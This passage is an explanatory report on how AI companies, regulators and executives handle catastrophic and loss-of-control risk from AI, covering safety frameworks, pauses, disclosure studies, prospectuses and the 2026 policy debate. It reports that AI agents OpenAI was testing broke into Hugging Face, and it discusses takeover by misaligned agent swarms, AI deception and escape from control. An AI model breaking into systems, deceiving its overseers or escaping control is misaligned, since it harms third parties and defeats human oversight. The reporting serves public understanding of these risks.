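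In its first framework, in 2024, Google DeepMind said it would pause development or deployment, or take extra precautions, if a model approached a threshold before safeguards were ready. In 2025 it added that whether it adopted the measures might depend on whether others did the same. The Future of Life Institute considers the earlier pause commitment effectively void, but Google DeepMind still says it will release a model only after an internal body has accepted the remaining risk.

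Meta's 2025 framework called for stopping development of any model that reached the company's "critical" level. One of the index's reviewers judged that Meta had backslid since then, and another criticism was that its board has no power over deployment. The texts provide less evidence on Meta than on Anthropic.

All four companies also signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards can't keep its risks within set limits. The promise makes no exception for competitive pressure, but each company sets its own limits and can keep the promise by making them loose.

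### Slowing down anyway

The index stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, and two of the companies have since slowed down. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the critical threshold for cyberattacks.

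Eleven days later, OpenAI paused work on training its most advanced models and moved resources to safety, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both the break-in and the Astra results as evidence of growing risk. OpenAI launched Astra in September.

This is the best available evidence that a framework can affect what a company does. OpenAI had defined the threshold more than a year earlier, tested for it, and published an unwelcome result. But the pause also followed an embarrassing security failure, so it's hard to know whether the framework alone would have led to it.

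At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and moved the start of its next training run from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained AI to research future models. Anthropic said no safety incident prompted the six-week training delay. Its policy did not clearly require any of these steps, which fits its claim that it would consider pausing even without a binding promise.

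*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so the announcement did little to hurt its standing with investors that day. The six-week delay was also short, and Anthropic chose its length.

Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. He wants to go more slowly, and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. More broadly, he argues that careful companies lead others to improve by setting an example. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to set that example, which encourages others to race as well.

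Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote that they would rather never create superintelligence than create it in a way that made humanity lose control of its future, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026). They propose limiting how far AI may exceed human abilities and requiring proof of adequate safeguards before each new level of capability. They also accept that even a perfectly aligned AI could escape control if it were far beyond human understanding.

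Their plan is much less precise than their warning. It would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies, that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, and that the proposal leaves open how the limits would be enforced. Both companies' calls for a wider slowdown also depend on others joining. By June, the Future of Life Institute had found no company willing to commit to slowing down first.

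### When the law requires a framework

Until recently, a company that published a safety framework had chosen to do so. That made the document reasonable evidence of its attitude. Several laws now require large developers to have one:

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. It has to cover how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, apply safeguards, and review both before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company.
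- New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have similar requirements and take effect at the start of 2027. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.
- The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. A voluntary code of practice gives them a way to comply. Companies that sign it always have to consider four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The documents go mainly to regulators, with public summaries where necessary.

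The three state laws count a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. This threshold is far below human extinction or permanent loss of control, so a company can comply by writing about a disaster on the scale of a plane crash.

OpenAI's documents show how a legal duty can change which risks a company acknowledges. Its Preparedness Framework has no tracked category named "loss of control". Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026, lists loss of control in its contents, alongside the other three risks in the EU code. OpenAI (2026) says it published this second framework to show how its practices fit the new legal requirements. A coder who read only the second framework would conclude that OpenAI treats loss of control as one of its four main risks, but the list follows the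 regulator's.

Anthropic also has both a compliance framework, which uses the legal definition of catastrophe, and a Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. The policy is better evidence of what Anthropic thinks, because no law requires it in that form.

For the same reason, coders should look for whatever a company publishes beyond its legal duties. They can probably learn more from OpenAI's announcement about Astra than from a page of definitions that a state legislature wrote. Omissions are also more informative now, because a company that publishes only the legal minimum has had an obvious opportunity to say more.

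The laws may also discourage ambitious promises, because a company that has to comply with its published framework takes a legal risk with every firm commitment it adds. This might help explain why thresholds remain vague and pledges conditional, although Anthropic gives a different reason for its own retreat. Companies also influenced the laws. GovAI describes voluntary frameworks like Anthropic's as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU.

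### Chinese projects

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have no safety frameworks of their own, but they signed the Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments, which a research institute under China's industry ministry published in 2024. Signatories promise to appoint someone responsible for AI safety, set up specialist teams, test their systems for security flaws and protect their data. They also promise to assess more thoroughly how people might abuse AI in frontier fields.

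As the Future of Life Institute presents them, these commitments concern misuse and ordinary reliability much more than loss of control. They contain no thresholds for dangerous capabilities and no promise to stop. The same text covers three companies, so it can't show how they differ.

Chinese policy addresses human control in general terms. Ethical norms from 2021 call for AI to remain under human control at all times and for people to be able to shut it down. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 recommends strict controls to stop anyone from using advanced AI to build weapons of mass destruction. Both documents are guidance, and the institute identified no binding national rule on how a company should reduce such risks or who should be responsible for them. Shanghai and Shenzhen have local rules for high-risk AI, but none of the three companies is based in either city.

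A Chinese developer therefore has less legal reason than a Californian one to publish a framework, and perhaps less reason to act before its government does. Its silence is therefore weaker evidence that it is indifferent to the risk. The index's reviewers nonetheless described leaving everything to official guidance as "complete passivity". That is a fair criticism of a company trying to build AGI, because official guidance doesn't yet cover how to control it.

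Reviewers praised Alibaba for being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and credited Z.ai with building safety research into its products. In late 2025, Z.ai's chief executive signed the call to ban superintelligence until it is controllable and has public support (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). A few weeks later, Z.ai sold shares to the public as a company working towards AGI.

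## What host firms tell investors and the public

A company that sells shares to the public has to tell buyers what could go wrong. For host firms such as Alphabet and Microsoft, these disclosures show their attitude to AI risk separately from anything their AI laboratories publish. Two large studies of such disclosures both found that companies write a great deal about ordinary dangers such as cyberattacks, and almost nothing about AI whose own abilities could cause mass harm.

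### Risks to the company and risks from it

Companies listed in the United States file a yearly report, called a 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator. The report's "Risk Factors" section must cover the most significant risks to the company or its shares. A company going public describes the same kinds of risk in a prospectus. Executives who leave something important out of either document can face lawsuits or prosecution.

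Sustainability reports and statements of AI principles are mostly voluntary. A company can use them to discuss harm to society at length, or not publish them at all.

Regulators want to hear about risks to the company, meaning anything that could reduce its profits or share value. The risks a company poses to other people overlap with these when the victims can sue or a regulator can impose a fine. In *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of its prospectus, SpaceX warns that its reusable vehicles will fly over populated land and that accidents could kill people. It gives the consequence as "substantial losses, including reputational harm and legal liability".

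An AI disaster that killed thousands of people would lead to lawsuits and new laws, so it would belong in a company's risk section if the company thought it likely enough. Extinction is an odder case because it would kill the shareholders along with everyone else, leaving nobody to sue and no way for an investor who had priced the risk correctly to profit. In September 2026, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* addressed this problem with mock risk factors for the AI companies preparing to list. The first warned investors that a company's products might "precipitate the collapse of civilization".

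A risk section informs investors, but it also protects the company from later claims that it hid something, as the Reuters reporter Echo Wang (2026) explains. Lawyers therefore have a reason to include risks that managers consider remote. But a company that admits its product is dangerous may help people who later sue over it. A filing is thus an imperfect guide to what executives believe, whether or not it mentions a risk.

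### What US annual filings cover

In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 10-K filings from over 7,000 companies, covering 2020 to 2024. Their keywords included "artificial general intelligence" and "AGI" as well as broader terms such as "machine learning". They checked 385 matches by hand and found only two that had nothing to do with AI.

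The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk section rose from 4% in the 2020 filings to 43% in the 2024 filings, with most of the rise after 2022. The rise included many companies that don't build or sell AI. In the 2024 filings, 26% of all companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the section that describes their business. Most wrote little about it, and the average was 2.7 sentences per company.

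Two of the researchers then read 444 sentences from the 2024 filings of 50 companies. They picked 20 companies at random, another 20 that had just mentioned AI as a risk for the first time without describing it as part of their business, and the 10 largest US technology companies. The technology companies averaged 17 sentences on legal risks, 11 on competition, 8 on risks to society and 2 on reputation. A sentence could count in more than one category. The figure for society is generous because it includes fears that criminals will use AI to attack the company.

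Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were all among the 10. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no sentence about dangerous AI capabilities in any of the 50 filings. They also found nothing about more familiar concerns, such as job losses from AI or its environmental harm. The absence of catastrophic risk is therefore part of a wider pattern in which companies leave out harms that are unlikely to cost them money.

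The big technology companies also tended to attribute any harm to outside causes. Meta told investors that it "may not have insight into, or control over, the practices of third parties" that use AI technologies. That is true, particularly of models that Meta has given away, but Meta chooses which models to release this way.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues compare these filings with earlier ones on climate change and cybersecurity, where companies often said little until regulators demanded more. They acknowledge that 10-Ks are a limited source for a company's position on AI, because the law requires companies to disclose only risks that matter to the business and its investors.

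### 24 risks at 200 companies

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group MIT FutureTech, looks beyond annual filings. It covers the world's top 100 listed companies by market value and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900.

The researchers collected most of the documents in January and February 2026. They searched each company's website for material on AI governance, fetched its latest annual report, and had AI agents look for anything they had missed. In June they tried to email 178 of the companies to ask for corrections, and 16 replied. Of the 539 documents in the final set, 41% were annual reports and 12% were sustainability reports. The rest included AI principles, corporate policies and investor presentations.

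A program searched these documents for 165 terms, from "AI" to "reward hacking", and extracted 7,085 passages. A language model, GPT-5.2, then checked each passage for acknowledgements of any of the 24 risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that combines 74 earlier lists. A passage counted if it recognised that a risk exists or is relevant, even if it didn't describe the company's response. The model also had to quote its evidence.

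To check the model, people independently coded 500 randomly chosen passages. The model agreed with the human coders on whether a passage acknowledged any risk better than they agreed with one another. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, ranged from 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and a human, and from 0.43 to 0.72 between two humans. Coders found it harder to agree on which risk a passage described. Pairs of human coders shared only about half to two-thirds of the labels that either had chosen.

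A person then reviewed all the evidence for each company and risk before making the final decision. This is far more checking than GCRI reported for its surveys, though the disagreement between human coders suggests that many individual decisions could have gone the other way.

Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged none of the 24 risks. In a random sample of 100 from the next 900, about 65 acknowledged none. Counting each sampled company as nine, Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 70%.

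The top 100 companies acknowledged an average of 2.9 risks each. Seventy-one described steps they were taking to manage AI risk, including at least three that acknowledged no risks.

The table compares the five most acknowledged risks with five that are more directly related to catastrophe. "Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception or self-copying that could help an AI cause mass harm. "Misalignment" means AI acting against human goals or values, and "competitive dynamics" means racing to build AI at the expense of safety. "Power centralisation" is the concentration of power among those who control advanced AI. The last column comes from a separate survey of experts.

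| Risk | Acknowledged by the 100 largest companies | Acknowledged by the 13 general-purpose AI developers among them | Experts' estimated chance of severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 85% | 39% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 62% | 50% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 46% | 36% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 69% | 44% |
| Devaluation of human creativity | 25% | 69% | 37% |
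| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 31% | 54% |
| Loss of human agency | 4% | 15% | 36% |
| Misalignment | 2% | 15% | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 0% | 0% | 53% |
| Power centralisation | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The names of the popular categories make companies look more worried about society than they are. The study counts PepsiCo under "weapons and cyberattacks" because it told investors that criminals might use AI to create better malware, which is a risk to PepsiCo itself. Alphabet is in the same category for a document on how its own models might automate cyberattacks. Apple and L'Oréal are listed under "devaluation of human creativity" for warnings about copyright, which are mostly about lawsuits. The study doesn't separate risks to companies from harms they might do to others, and a count of only the latter would be lower.

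### The 13 developers

Thirteen of the 100 largest companies had developed general-purpose AI models: Alibaba, Alphabet, Amazon, AMD, Apple, China Mobile, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Salesforce, Samsung and Tencent. They acknowledged more risks than the other companies did, an average of 8.1 each. Eleven (85%) acknowledged the risk of discrimination, and two (15%) acknowledged the risk of misalignment.

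Those two were Alphabet and IBM. For Alphabet, Saeri and colleagues quote the first version of Google DeepMind's safety framework, published in May 2024, which says that protection against AI systems "acting adversarially against humans" may require additions to the framework. This thin acknowledgement came from the AI project. The study counts a subsidiary's document towards its parent when it clearly represents the parent's position, so the result for Alphabet can't show what the rest of the company thinks. The evidence for IBM is a guide to AI agents, which warns that an agent might use deception to reach its goal.

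With only 13 companies, each accounts for almost 8 percentage points. If the coders overlooked one company's statement on misalignment, the true figure is 23% instead of 15%. A few coding mistakes wouldn't reverse the contrast with discrimination, because at least nine of the 13 must have acknowledged discrimination but not misalignment. The figures have no sampling error, because the 13 are all of the developers that the study identified in the top 100.

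The study's figures for developers in the top 1,000 are much less reliable. The random draw added only two developers, Baidu and China Telecom, and each counts nine times, so together they make up 18 of the 31 companies that the estimate represents.

The 13 are also a poor match for the companies trying to build AGI. Nvidia and AMD mainly sell chips, and China Mobile is a phone company. Alphabet, Meta, Alibaba and Baidu are the only firms in the sample of 200 whose main role in the AI industry is developing general-purpose models. Six of the 13 are among the 22 firms that either say they are trying to build AGI or do AGI research: Alibaba, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Tencent. Of these six, only Alphabet acknowledged misalignment.

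Saeri and colleagues chose companies by the market value of their shares in December 2025. This excluded several of the most important developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, which had no publicly traded shares. The omission probably makes AI developers seem to say less than they do, since OpenAI and Anthropic have published far more about AI escaping human control than most of the 13 have.

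Some of the results are already out of date. Meta added loss of control to its safety framework in April 2026, two months after the main search ended. SpaceX (which now owns xAI) and Anthropic have since gone public, and both have frameworks that cover loss of control. If nothing else changed, a repeat of the study would probably find that five of 15 developers (33%) acknowledged misalignment, double the published figure but still well below the figure for discrimination.

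### What experts think companies should mention

A company might reasonably leave out a risk that isn't serious. To test this explanation, Saeri and colleagues used their earlier survey, in which 272 experts on AI risk rated the same list over three rounds. The experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody took additional precautions. Catastrophic harm could include more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

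The risks that worried the experts most weren't the ones that companies acknowledged most. The rank correlation was −0.16, where 1 means that two rankings match perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. The comparison covers only 23 risks, leaving out AI welfare because the experts' data on it were unreliable, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from −0.54 to 0.28. That range is consistent with a modest relationship in either direction, but not with a close match.

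The clearest mismatch is over competitive dynamics, which experts ranked second of the 23 risks but only one of the 200 companies acknowledged. That company, the Dutch professional information provider Wolters Kluwer, wrote that "some vendors may be tempted to cut corners" to stay competitive. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues centers on this risk, but none of the 15 developers in the sample raised it.

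For misalignment, the mismatch is smaller than Saeri and colleagues suggest. They describe it as one of the severe risks that companies neglect, but their experts ranked it 14th of 23. The experts estimated a 39.3% chance of severe or catastrophic harm from misalignment and a 39.4% chance from discrimination. These ratings don't support treating misalignment as the greater danger before 2030. Such similar ratings also make it hard to explain why developers acknowledged discrimination more than five times as often. Because the ratings combine severe and catastrophic harm, they don't show which risk the experts thought more likely to end in extinction.

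Responsibility is a better reason to expect developers to mention misalignment. The experts rated how responsible general-purpose developers should be for dealing with each risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. Misalignment and dangerous capabilities received the highest scores, both 4.9. Saeri and colleagues found no apparent link between a company's responsibility for a risk and its willingness to acknowledge it. But that finding doesn't mean much for developers, because their scores ranged only from 4.0 to 4.9, which leaves hardly any variation to compare.

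Companies were more likely to acknowledge risks that threatened their own industry, as one would expect if they mostly report what could hurt them. Each additional point on a five-point scale of vulnerability raised the chance of acknowledgement by 7.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 10.8). Even when experts considered an industry extremely vulnerable to a risk, companies in that industry failed to acknowledge it 77% of the time.

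Saeri and colleagues propose that all large companies report on a short common list of risks, plus others that depend on their industry and their role in AI. A developer would then presumably have to address misalignment whether or not it threatened profits. They point to climate reporting in the United Kingdom, where listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors after the government required them to publish the figures. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because nobody can measure how likely an AI is to escape control the way a company can measure its emissions in tonnes.

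### Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon

The two studies are fairly consistent on the annual reports of the four big American hosts. The companies' filings for 2024 didn't mention dangerous AI capabilities. Saeri and colleagues collected each company's most recent annual report along with other documents, and found no acknowledgement of misalignment in any of those for Microsoft, Meta or Amazon.

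The search terms didn't include "AGI", "superintelligence", "loss of control" or "extinction". Adding them would probably have turned up few extra passages, because a passage on any of those subjects would almost always also contain the word "AI".

Alphabet and Amazon do count as acknowledging dangerous capabilities, but the quoted evidence again comes from safety frameworks. Amazon's framework warns that AI that can do AI research by itself could speed up the development of models that help people make chemical or biological weapons.

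In its annual report for 2025, Meta warned investors that attackers might compromise its source code and model weights, which it called "valuable intellectual property". Anthropic's safety policy covers such theft because a hostile state could use a stolen model to cause a catastrophe. Both concerns are legitimate, but an investor who read only Meta's description would think of theft mainly as a loss of property.

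### What AGI developers put in a prospectus

Four companies that are building AGI, or something very close to it, went public in 2026, two of them in Hong Kong in January. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, raised about $558 million and claimed to be the world's first listed company focused on AGI models, CGTN (2026) reported. MiniMax started trading the next day, according to Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*.

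Z.ai warned investors about the burden of complying with Chinese rules on censorship, data security and military uses of AI, according to The Biggish's *Zhipu AI IPO prospectus flags compliance burden from six Chinese AI regulations*. The warnings the article describes are all about risks to Z.ai, but it doesn't establish that the prospectus left out loss of control over AI. The article is also a weak source, since it confuses the amount Z.ai raised with the value of the company.

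SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in New York in June. It presented itself to investors largely as an AI company. In its prospectus, AI made up 93% of the $28.5 trillion market it hoped to serve, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026).

SpaceX's prospectus has a long passage on the legal risks of the company's AI products and its social network, X. The problems listed include deepfakes, bias, defamation, "sycophancy" (a model's tendency to flatter its users) and "AI deception". The passage doesn't define "AI deception". The term could mean fake content, or it could refer to loss of control, since safety researchers worry a great deal about models that deceive the people in charge of them.

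SpaceX is much more specific about its chatbot, Grok, which has a "Spicy" mode for images and an "Unhinged" mode for voice. It warns that these modes could produce explicit or abusive material and lead to lawsuits, investigations and a loss of advertisers. Authorities in several countries were already investigating allegations that people had used the company's AI to create explicit images without consent and sexualised images of children.

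The same passage mentions the frontier AI laws in California and New York because such rules could raise SpaceX's costs, delay its products or force it to remove features. It does not describe the disasters that the laws are meant to prevent.

In May, before the sale, former OpenAI employees and several nonprofits published a letter to interest investors in the "unpriced risks" from xAI's poor safety record, according to the website of Encode, an AI policy group. SOC Investment Group, a shareholder organisation, objected that SpaceX's filing didn't mention Elon Musk's statement in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up", Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reported. SOC also asked whether SpaceX should have considered lowering xAI's value in its accounts, given how many staff had left.

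Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft prospectus to the SEC on 1 June, which allowed the regulator to review it before investors saw it. No public version had appeared by 6 September, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Anthropic published the document in October and listed in November.

Mowshowitz reads the filing as treating slow progress on self-improving AI as a risk to the company. People who study catastrophic risk usually worry instead that such progress will be too fast for anyone to control, and Anthropic's own safety policy has a threshold for it. An accurate prospectus has to cover both risks, because shareholders would lose money if Anthropic fell behind or had to stop.

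OpenAI's own filing is still confidential, so the company has not yet had to show investors a risk section.

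## What leaders, lobbyists and employees say in politics

In July 2017, Mark Zuckerberg said that people who drum up doomsday scenarios about AI were being "pretty irresponsible". The following February, Eric Schmidt, who had just stepped down as Alphabet's executive chairman, told a security conference in Munich that the scenarios seen in films would not happen for a decade or two. In 2018, Baum counted both men among the sceptics about superintelligence. He worried that companies might spread such scepticism to avoid regulation, as tobacco companies had spread doubt about the link between smoking and cancer.

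By late 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies were telling lawmakers that AI might escape human control, and the most prominent sceptics of this claim were in and around the White House. The companies' lobbying has been less consistent than their leaders' speeches.

### What the heads of the companies say

The table gives a recent statement by each leader on the danger or the need for limits, and the political remedy he has backed.

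| Leader | Statement | Date | Remedy backed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sundar Pichai, Alphabet | The underlying risk of catastrophe is "actually pretty high", but people will rise to meet it | June 2025 | Voluntary controls and audits |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Humans must always control AI | November 2026 | A global pact |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Superintelligence will raise "novel safety concerns" | July 2025 | Voluntary controls and audits |
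| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | "There is no path forward without regulation" | Around 1 December 2026 | Regulation, in general terms |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "We need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people" | November 2026 | Shared limits and mandatory national rules |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" | September 2026 | Laws that let the government block training or release |
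| Elon Musk, xAI and SpaceX | "Dario is right" | September 2026 | Voluntary controls and audits |

Schmidt has changed his mind more than anyone in the table. He invested in Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, and in March 2025 he co-wrote a strategy paper that treats superintelligence as a threat to national security. But he had left Alphabet by then, so his change of mind is not evidence about the company.

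Zuckerberg's position has changed less. In the July 2025 letter that announced Meta's plans for "personal superintelligence", he wrote that the company would have to be rigorous about the risks and careful about which models it gave away. He probably wouldn't have acknowledged those risks in 2017, but he didn't mention extinction or loss of control in the letter.

Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, uses the strongest language at the company. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, was calmer in a February 2025 podcast interview. He argued that nobody could deploy a powerful AI unless a person was legally answerable for it, and he expected this to hold companies back. Liability is a sensible protection against ordinary accidents, but it is less useful against a disaster that leaves nobody to sue.

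Altman's view of the danger has stayed roughly the same while his view of regulation has changed. In 2015 he called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes this line alongside similar ones from Amodei and Musk. In 2023 his company, OpenAI, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it would "operate as if these risks are existential", and he asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous".

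Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Altman was back on Capitol Hill, where he told reporters that he had discussed the need to "pace" AI with White House officials. He went further in his post of 30 November, which NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces, writing that limits on superintelligence were "not a natural position" for him, but that he loved people more than technology.

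Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation since 2017. According to Scher and colleagues, he is in the race to build it anyway because he believes the race would happen without him. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk endorsed Amodei but added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding back a release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing.

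### Amodei's two proposals

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, which he accepted had done little damage. He feared, though, that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

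He also explained why he hadn't supported a pause in 2023, when thousands of people signed a letter asking for one. He said the models of the time couldn't plan, deceive or hack well enough for anyone to learn much from them, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger. His argument depends on that research going well, because otherwise the industry will reach the same point a year or two later with much the same problem.

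The essay, dated 12 September, proposed three steps:

- AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
- The United States and its allies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, including a way to check that everyone complies.

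Altman agreed the same weekend and promised to admit evaluators too. Hassabis and Musk also backed the call, which WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) called "a rare meeting of the minds". It did not list Zuckerberg or Nadella among the backers. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Altman accepted the principle and the first step, but Musk made no commitment in his three-word statement.

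On 30 November, Amodei outlined a law based on the plan. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists its five parts. Companies would have to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build the next one. Finally, companies would have to meet safety thresholds before going further.

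The waiting period is the most concrete of these ideas, but it isn't very restrictive. If training took no time, a 90-day wait would still allow four new generations of models a year, and a 60-day wait would allow six. It would mainly stop AI from improving itself continuously without people having time to check the results. The safety thresholds could slow progress far more, depending on who sets them and how strictly.

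Amodei now wants the government to be able to stop a training run. The proposal goes well beyond his June 2025 request for a federal standard under which companies would publish how they test for dangers and reduce them.

Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence on the same day. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company cited the competitive disadvantage of its pause in training as a reason for common standards. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' race model.

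That day, Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Hassabis is Alphabet's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's chair, so he now speaks for the parent company as well as the project.

### "Regulatory capture"

The most influential reply came from David Sacks, a technology investor who had been President Trump's "AI czar" and still led his council of science advisers. On 13 September he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier, so they needed nobody's permission. He added that if they insisted on their preferred rules first, people would know that it was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an industry's attempt to turn regulation to its own advantage.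 Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), a sympathetic column, reproduces his post at length.

Sacks had a point in November when he said that audits and evaluators are fixed costs, which a large company can absorb and a start-up can't. Anthropic was about to sell shares in September, and rules that held back smaller rivals would have made those shares more attractive.

The charge fits some of Amodei's ideas better than others. A compulsory wait between models would mainly affect the leading companies, and it isn't a fixed cost. It might help their rivals catch up, although a speed limit that applied equally to every company would tend to preserve the leaders' advantage. OpenAI's proposal would apply only to a few companies with the resources to build frontier models and would spare start-ups and researchers, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias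 para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026). VandeHei and Allen note the opposite objection, that small models can be dangerous too, especially when anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

Sacks's advice to slow down voluntarily is weaker than it looks. He told the two companies to stop pretending that they needed an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. But he also wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for them "to agree not to build it". An agreement between two dominant companies to hold back a product is the kind that worries antitrust lawyers. Either company could slow down alone, as both have done briefly, but it would have to trust the other not to use the time to get ahead.

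Critics also doubt the evaluators' independence. In his essay, Amodei suggested METR as an evaluator, a nonprofit that tests AI models and had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that METR takes no money from AI companies but has received some from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Anthropic has since hired the consultancy Accenture as another evaluator, for $1 billion over five years, which gives Accenture an obvious reason to be lenient. These are good arguments for having someone other than the companies choose and pay the evaluators, but not for doing without evaluators.

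Trump rejected both the plan and its premise. On 14 September he called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Sacks told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026)). The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI industry, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The governments of the two countries that matter most to a slowdown therefore both rejected the proposal, for nearly opposite reasons.

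Others thought Amodei had asked for too little. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with him that commercial races are dangerous, but didn't think the industry should police itself, least of all under the head of the company that was winning. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reported that Representative Ro Khanna demanded a ban on self-improving AI, criminal penalties for companies, and Amodei's own estimate of the probability of doom. Amodei had already given an estimate in 2023, when he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10% to 25%.

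Representative Ted Lieu asked whether Amodei would certify that Anthropic could turn off its models and agents, now and in the future. In July, Lieu had introduced a bill that would require AI companies to maintain a way to shut their systems down. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently.

Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that by late October, people in Congress and the White House had grown tired of AI executives and saw them as a political liability.

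### A voluntary accord

On 29 September, the leaders of six companies went to the White House and signed a one-page accord with Trump. Pichai, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Brockman and Musk signed, along with Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company promised four layers of control over its models:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks those controls
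- an outside auditor that assesses them
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

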